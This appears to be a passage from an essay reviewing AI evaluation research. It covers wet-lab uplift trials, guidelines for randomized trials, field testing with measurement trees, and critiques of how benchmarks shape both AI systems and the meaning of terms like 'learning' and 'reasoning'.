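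The trial can't show what newer models would do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by two research organisations, SecureBio and RAND, of the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis confirmed that the models often gave bad advice, and found that models from 2026 advised more accurately. Better advice would probably help, but a novice still has to ask for it, understand it and carry it out by hand, so measuring the effect would take another trial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* uses 100 routine laboratory tasks to test how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data, but it doesn't measure how well a person does laboratory work with an AI's help.

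The trial by Hong and colleagues measured the completion of set tasks in a well-equipped laboratory. This is only part of what people mean by the risk of a biological attack, the danger that prompted the trial. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them. They also switched off the safety filters that might have blocked help in ordinary use. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

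### Guidelines for trials with people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework, groups 33 guidelines under five principles, four of which come from a standard work on experiments in social science. A trial should measure the intended construct, show that AI caused the difference, specify which people and settings the result covers, and have enough data to support the conclusion. Researchers should also publish enough detail for others to check and repeat the work.

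According to the framework, the word "uplift", the usual name for what these trials measure, has conflicting meanings. RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute has used it for studies of how bad actors could use AI to cause harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model. A policymaker comparing three reports on uplift could therefore be comparing measurements of different things.

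AI also causes practical problems for the usual methods. In a drug trial, the drug stays the same throughout, and the guidelines recommend pinning the model version so that the AI does too. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 on 7 August. This is closer to what real users would have had, but it makes it harder to say which model produced the result. Participants in the group without AI may also use it secretly. Four of the 76 in the internet group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

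The guidelines set a threshold of P = 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect. When Hong and colleagues considered only the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did better at growing cells (P = 0.025). Many journals would call that significant, but it does not meet the guidelines' threshold. The guidelines also recommend treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and models, which matters more for AI than for most subjects because the models change quickly.

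### Evaluation in the field

Laboratory trials still differ from ordinary use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, from the longer-term results of people using it. A benchmark can show whether a tutoring system explains fractions correctly, but not whether pupils learn fractions or stop doing their homework because the system does it for them.

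They recommend field testing, in which researchers study what happens when people use a system in realistic conditions, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it fail. They also want the people a system affects to help define the problem at the start. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't show that such evaluations lead to better decisions. Field studies are also slow, expensive and harder to control.

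Education researchers have nevertheless begun to produce this sort of evidence. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers on the causal effects of generative AI in education, up from 20 in the previous review, in March. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools, so the review warns against generalising broadly to them.

Evaluators who collect several kinds of evidence have to combine them. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) propose a "measurement tree", with the data at the bottom and each point above summarising the points below it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where several of them work, has used such trees to combine results from benchmarks, red teaming and field tests.

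Suppose a system receives two ratings for accuracy, 1 and 3, and two for usefulness, both 2. Taking the average at every point in the tree gives 2 for accuracy, 2 for usefulness and 2 overall. Taking the maximum gives 3 for accuracy, 2 for usefulness and 3 overall. For a measure of harm, the maximum may be the better choice, because one serious failure could matter more than many good results. The tree shows which rule was chosen, so people can dispute it, but the mathematics doesn't determine which rule is right. Greenberg and colleagues note that their trees don't yet include good measures of uncertainty, and are therefore better for describing a system than for comparing it with others.

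Impacts depend most on society, so an evaluator who studied only the model would miss some changes in them. A model whose outputs never changed could still help people more if they learned to use it well, or harm them more if a school came to rely on it.

### When benchmarks change what they measure

Several critics argue that AI benchmarks affect both the systems they measure and the meaning of the words people use to describe those systems. By contrast, a thermometer reading may lead someone to turn on the heating, but it doesn't change what temperature is.

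The effect on systems is well established. Developers want high scores, so they prepare models for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed experimentally how much of newer models' apparent lead on MMLU came from practice with similar questions. Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law, which is roughly the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

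Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that Goodhart's law doesn't go far enough, because it assumes the target stays the same while the measure drifts away from it, when in fact the target changes too. Suppose researchers start with a broad idea of learning that includes adapting to a changing environment, but test it with fixed tasks because these are easier to score. Developers build systems that do well on the tasks, and the field gradually starts using "learning" to mean what those systems do. Nobody then notices that adaptation is missing, because the test matches the new definition.

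His remedy is for evaluators to state what ability they are claiming, work out what a system would need in order to have it, and check whether a system without it could pass the test. He applies this to a proposal for machines that learn on their own, and concludes that the proposal's tests again reduce open-ended learning to fixed tasks. This single example doesn't show that the meaning of a word has changed across the field. He says it would count against his approach if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions just as well as the tests his approach produces.

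Branford and Kraft are more concerned with power. They argue that high scores bring companies prestige and trust, and that the cost of competing concentrates these rewards in rich laboratories. Popular benchmarks can also become unofficial standards. For example, many evaluators measure toxic language with the same automated scoring tool, so its definition of toxicity spreads to the systems they approve. Branford and Kraft also point out that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath and that this remained secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

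The critics who claim that many prominent benchmarks achieve nothing except misleading the public and excluding outsiders go too far. Some benchmarks have ranked models reliably, as the ImageNet results show. Their evidence that benchmarks lack validity also relies on the review by Bean and colleagues, whose reviewers often disagreed with each other. The critics also argue, but don't demonstrate, that scores have changed what the public means by "reasoning". A survey repeated over several years could test this claim.

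Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, makes the broadest claim, that evaluations help create what they observe. She recommends using World Values Survey data to describe whose values a model's answers resemble, rather than declaring what the model's values ought to be. This approach can avoid the need to choose a correct answer, but someone still has to choose the questions and the comparison countries.

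One reply to all these critics is that a score's effects are separate from its accuracy. This fits Borsboom's causal account of validity, but Messick, like Wallach and colleagues, treats consequences as part of validity. Still, the separation has a practical advantage. If a company used an accurate count of demeaning text to stop disabled people from writing about their own lives, calling the count invalid would lead engineers to fix a count that already works, when the company should change its policy instead.

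But some consequences make a score less accurate. Once developers train models on multiple-choice exercises, a score of 70% on MMLU is weaker evidence of knowledge than it was. Evaluators can recheck validity whenever the systems or the training change, without treating every social effect as a flaw in the test. Poor pay for annotators, for example, which Branford and Kraft also criticise, is unjust whether or not the annotations are accurate.

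Changes in meaning are harder to classify. If people started calling a model unbiased because it had scored 95% for even-handedness, the score would still accurately measure equal treatment. But a user who relied on it to judge whether the model had left out an inconvenient fact would be using the wrong number.
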